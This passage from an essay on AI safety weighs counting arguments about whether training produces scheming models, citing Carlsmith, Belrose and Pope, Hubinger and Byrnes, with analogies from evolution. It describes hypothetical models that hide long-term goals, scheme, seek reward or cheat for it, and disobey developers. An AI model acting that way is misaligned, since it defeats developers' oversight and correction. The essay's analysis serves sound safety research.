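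Carlsmith again uses restaurants as an analogy. If 100 Chinese and ten Mexican restaurants are placed independently at random within ten miles of Bob's house, the chance that the nearest is Chinese is 91 per cent. But if the Chinese restaurants are all on one street, they amount to a single location, and the chance falls to one in 11. Schemer-like goals might cluster in this way. A model that cares only about the current episode would need a longer time horizon to adopt any of them, and if that change is hard to make, all of them are far from its current goal.

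Carlsmith thinks the small steps that SGD takes are a relatively strong objection. To turn a model whose goal is gold coins in this episode into one whose goal is gold coins for all time, SGD must make a series of tiny changes, each of which raises the reward. A model that is only partly a schemer may get no extra reward, so no gradient would lead towards scheming. In Maynard Smith's account of protein evolution, the same obstacle arises when two mutations are useful only together. Carlsmith does not think this rules out such a change, because a space with so many dimensions may contain a gradual route.

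Training can also reach some other goals more easily. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins might first learn to collect round gold things. Narrowing that goal to gold coins seems a smaller change than extending it to all of time, particularly if the model's "goal" is a messy set of habits that all concern the current episode.

A model might also acquire an ambitious long-term goal as a by-product of training, before it understands its situation, and begin to scheme only once it does. This would not require a gradient towards scheming. Carlsmith considers the appearance of such a goal one of the weaker parts of the usual story, since developers can penalise overly ambitious behaviour before the model knows how to hide it. However, a model trained on a vast amount of text may understand its situation almost from the start, which would leave developers little time.

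### The overfitting parody

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers the strict argument with a parody. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it has not seen. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect SGD to produce one, but networks usually generalise.

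One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training problems. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these gets at least half of the remaining problems right. If SGD picked at random from the functions that fit, it would never find one this accurate, yet the trained network did generalise to new problems.

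Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the overfitting solutions exist by training "poisoned" networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53 per cent of the test data right, when guessing would get 50 per cent. These networks were close in weight space to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 per cent.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. They reject the principle altogether and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith's figure is at least 250 times higher, but it applies only to models that already have coherent goals and understand their situation.

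The parody refutes any argument that predicts what training will produce only by counting functions, but it does not show that training avoids schemers. A schemer can generalise well, because it does what earns reward on new problems as long as that serves its long-term goal.

### Functions, programs and weights

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made a counting argument for deception, replied to the parody that one should count settings of the weights, or programs, instead of functions. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complex one, because a simple function leaves more of the network free to vary.

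In the addition example, suppose the weights are a long string of random bits that a computer runs as a program. If a program for addition needs 2,000 particular bits and the rest can be anything, random bits produce one with probability 2^(−2,000). A program that memorises the training answers needs about 14,000 bits to store them, so random bits produce one with probability at most about 2^(−14,000). The memorising programs compute far more functions, but the adding programs outnumber them by about 2^12,000 to one.

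The volume tests on image classifiers fit this reply. Scherlis and Belrose found a smaller region around a poisoned network than around a normal one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same for two sets of images, even when the wrongly labelled examples amounted to only about 3 per cent of the original data. The overfitting argument can therefore fail even if a solution's share of the space predicts whether training finds it, as long as the space measured is the one that training searches.

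The implications of the corrected count for goals are less clear. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. A program that must have the goal "helpfulness" has to use some of its bits to specify that goal, but if any goal will do, those bits can be random.

This can be written as a formula. Suppose that all capable models share the same basic machinery. A non-schemer needs g bits to specify its goal. A schemer can leave those bits random but needs m extra bits for the reasoning that scheming involves. Schemers then outnumber non-schemers by about

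2^(g − m) to one.

If m is larger than g, non-schemers are in the majority. Carlsmith's discussion of simplicity suggests that g may be small, because a model that already understands honesty can point to the concept without defining it again. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient labelling system needs at most 50 bits per concept on average, so more than 50 bits of extra machinery would cancel the schemers' advantage. But Byrnes argued that any AI powerful enough to be dangerous can already plan ahead and deceive, which would make m small too. Nobody has measured m or g.

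The formula also assumes that a model stores its goal in a separate slot. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that a goal is just a compact description of the resulting behaviour. They compare the opposing view with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's complaint that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since the two go together in nature. A frog needs only to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet. This is less reassuring for an AI system that will meet new situations, where its habits may stop working, just as snapping at black dots would stop feeding the frog if the dots were no longer flies.

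Hubinger and Belrose agree that counting functions is a mistake and that a valid calculation would have to start from the distribution of starting weights. Hubinger accepts that we don't understand weight space well enough to count goals in it effectively. Belrose doesn't consider such a calculation a counting argument, because it uses the actual probabilities instead of assuming that all possibilities are equally likely.

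### What the success of deep learning implies about goals

Carlsmith replied to the parody that uncertainty about training's biases still leaves cause for concern. Suppose we expect Bob to go to the cinema because his city has ten cinemas for every golf course, but he goes golfing. We have still learned little about his taste in food, and the city's large number of Chinese restaurants is still some reason to expect him to eat a Chinese meal. Likewise, SGD's avoidance of overfitting is evidence about goals only if schemers share whatever property makes overfitting networks hard to find.

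Simplicity is an obvious candidate for that property, but it could favour schemers, because their goals can be simpler, or non-schemers, because they can do without some of the reasoning. If training strongly favoured the simplest goal and its path didn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with whatever long-term goal was simplest, such as maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this prediction, and the usual stories about scheming involve goals with some connection to the training task.

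Belrose and Pope respond that the hazy argument can be parodied, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. Many researchers once gave that possibility substantial weight. They were wrong, but that does not make their earlier uncertainty unreasonable. The disagreement is largely about how much we can infer about goals from the evidence on ordinary generalisation.

The video game in which an agent ran to the right instead of towards the coin offers a little evidence that training doesn't choose purely at random among the goals that fit the data. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that putting the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. The agent could have learned any of a huge number of strange rules that fitted those levels, but it learned to go to the coin. However, the agent was far too simple to scheme, and the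 developers knew which situation to add.

### Choosing a measure

Saying that friendly goals are rare requires a way to measure sets of goals. The set of possible goals is infinite, so a plain count is meaningless, as Carlsmith acknowledges. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a straight line drawn at random between two points on the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

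- If you pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats all possibilities equally, but they describe the possibilities differently. Goals raise the same problem. Suppose a model's time horizon can be anywhere from one hour to a million hours, and an episode lasts 100 hours. If every hour is equally likely, the chance that the horizon extends beyond the episode is 99.99 per cent. If every tenfold range (1 to 10 hours, 10 to 100 hours, and so on) is equally likely, the chance is only 67 per cent.

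One commenter on the post replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable measure, unless someone built very specific information about human values into the measure. This is plausible, but premise 3 is still the weak point despite the paradox, because even if the choice of measure matters little to whether friendly goals are rare, it matters a great deal to whether their rarity predicts anything. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Such animals usually have legs anyway, because evolution does not draw sequences at random.

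For a neural network, the distribution of starting weights is the least arbitrary measure. Training uses it, and it avoids the infinite volumes that Scherlis and Belrose found when they counted all weight settings equally. But we can use it to calculate a goal's share only if we can tell which weights produce that goal. It also describes random networks at the start of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, rather than the model that later training starts from.

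### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Mutations are random with respect to fitness, whereas a gradient is calculated from how each weight affects the loss. In a network with a billion weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the loss by only about 1/30,000 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. SGD can therefore follow a direction that random changes would almost never find, which weakens the argument that a goal is hard to reach because it has a small share of the possibilities. But the gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes, so it can't guide SGD towards a goal that lowers the loss only once it is complete, or favour one of two goals that produce the same loss.

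The genotypes in a neutral network all share a phenotype, but the models in a low-loss region need only share their performance in training. A model could move through such a region from one goal to another without changing its loss, just as the image classifiers of Lubana and colleagues changed which cue they used. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* similarly argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. Connection in weight space is therefore not reassuring in itself, because a path that lets training leave a harmful goal without raising the loss could also let it leave a benign one.

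The starting point matters in both searches, but developers have more control over theirs, because they choose the text for pretraining, while evolution has to begin with whatever organisms exist. Gyges argues that this text contains so much about people that the models we can build are concentrated in a small, structured part of the space of minds. Pretraining also gives a model concepts that later training can turn into goals. Evolution could not make people pursue genetic fitness directly, because for most of human history nobody had the concept. A pretrained model already has concepts of honesty and helpfulness, but it also has concepts of reward, deception and malice, and the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a little fine-tuning can strengthen the wrong one.

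The largest gap is that researchers have no accepted map from weights to goals. A folding program can assign a shape to any RNA sequence, but no program can assign a goal to a set of weights, and researchers disagree about whether every network has a goal. Until they have such a map, they can measure how often training produces particular behaviours, but they cannot compare those frequencies with the share of weight space that a goal occupies.

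### Which goals the geometry favours

On the four-bit chain, the walk always reaches the rare target, 1111, whether we label it the benign goal or the harmful one. Geometry can make a rare outcome easy to reach, but it doesn't determine whether that outcome is good. A goal's share of weight space may instead matter more than geometry, as in the simulations where RNA populations found common shapes first. Even then, we would have to find out which goals are common.

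People who expect rare benign goals to be reachable can point to the coin experiment and to training's general success at finding rare functions that generalise. They can also argue that the target is larger than premise 2 suggests. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, developers don't need an AI whose long-term goals would be good for us even if it pursued them to the extreme, and can instead aim for systems that don't have such goals at all. Dingle and colleagues answered Salisbury similarly, arguing that many different RNA shapes would do the same job.

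Some of the evidence that training can easily reach harmful dispositions comes from fine-tuning, where models learned broad misalignment even though a narrower disposition also fitted the data. Flawed rewards are another reason for concern. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* identifies three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum reward: seeking reward or something close to it, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the right behaviour. If the reward sometimes favours disobeying the developer, the motivation the developer intended does not earn the maximum. In evolutionary terms, the intended motivation is below the fitness peak, so making the peak easier to reach would lead training away from that motivation.

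Training may stop before it gets that far. The same essay notes that current models often fail to learn ways of cheating that would earn more reward, because they never try them during training. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. This lack of exploration protects benign dispositions, but it would also prevent training from removing harmful ones. The essay predicts that the influence of pretraining will shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning.

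Those who expect training to find common goals can cite phenotypic bias in RNA and the agreement between SGD and random sampling in some small networks. That evidence supports a link between how much of weight space a goal occupies and how likely training is to find it, but it doesn't show that most of weight space corresponds to harmful goals just because most goals we can describe are harmful. A single goal may occupy a large part of the weights that perform well, or almost none of them, however many other goals we can describe.
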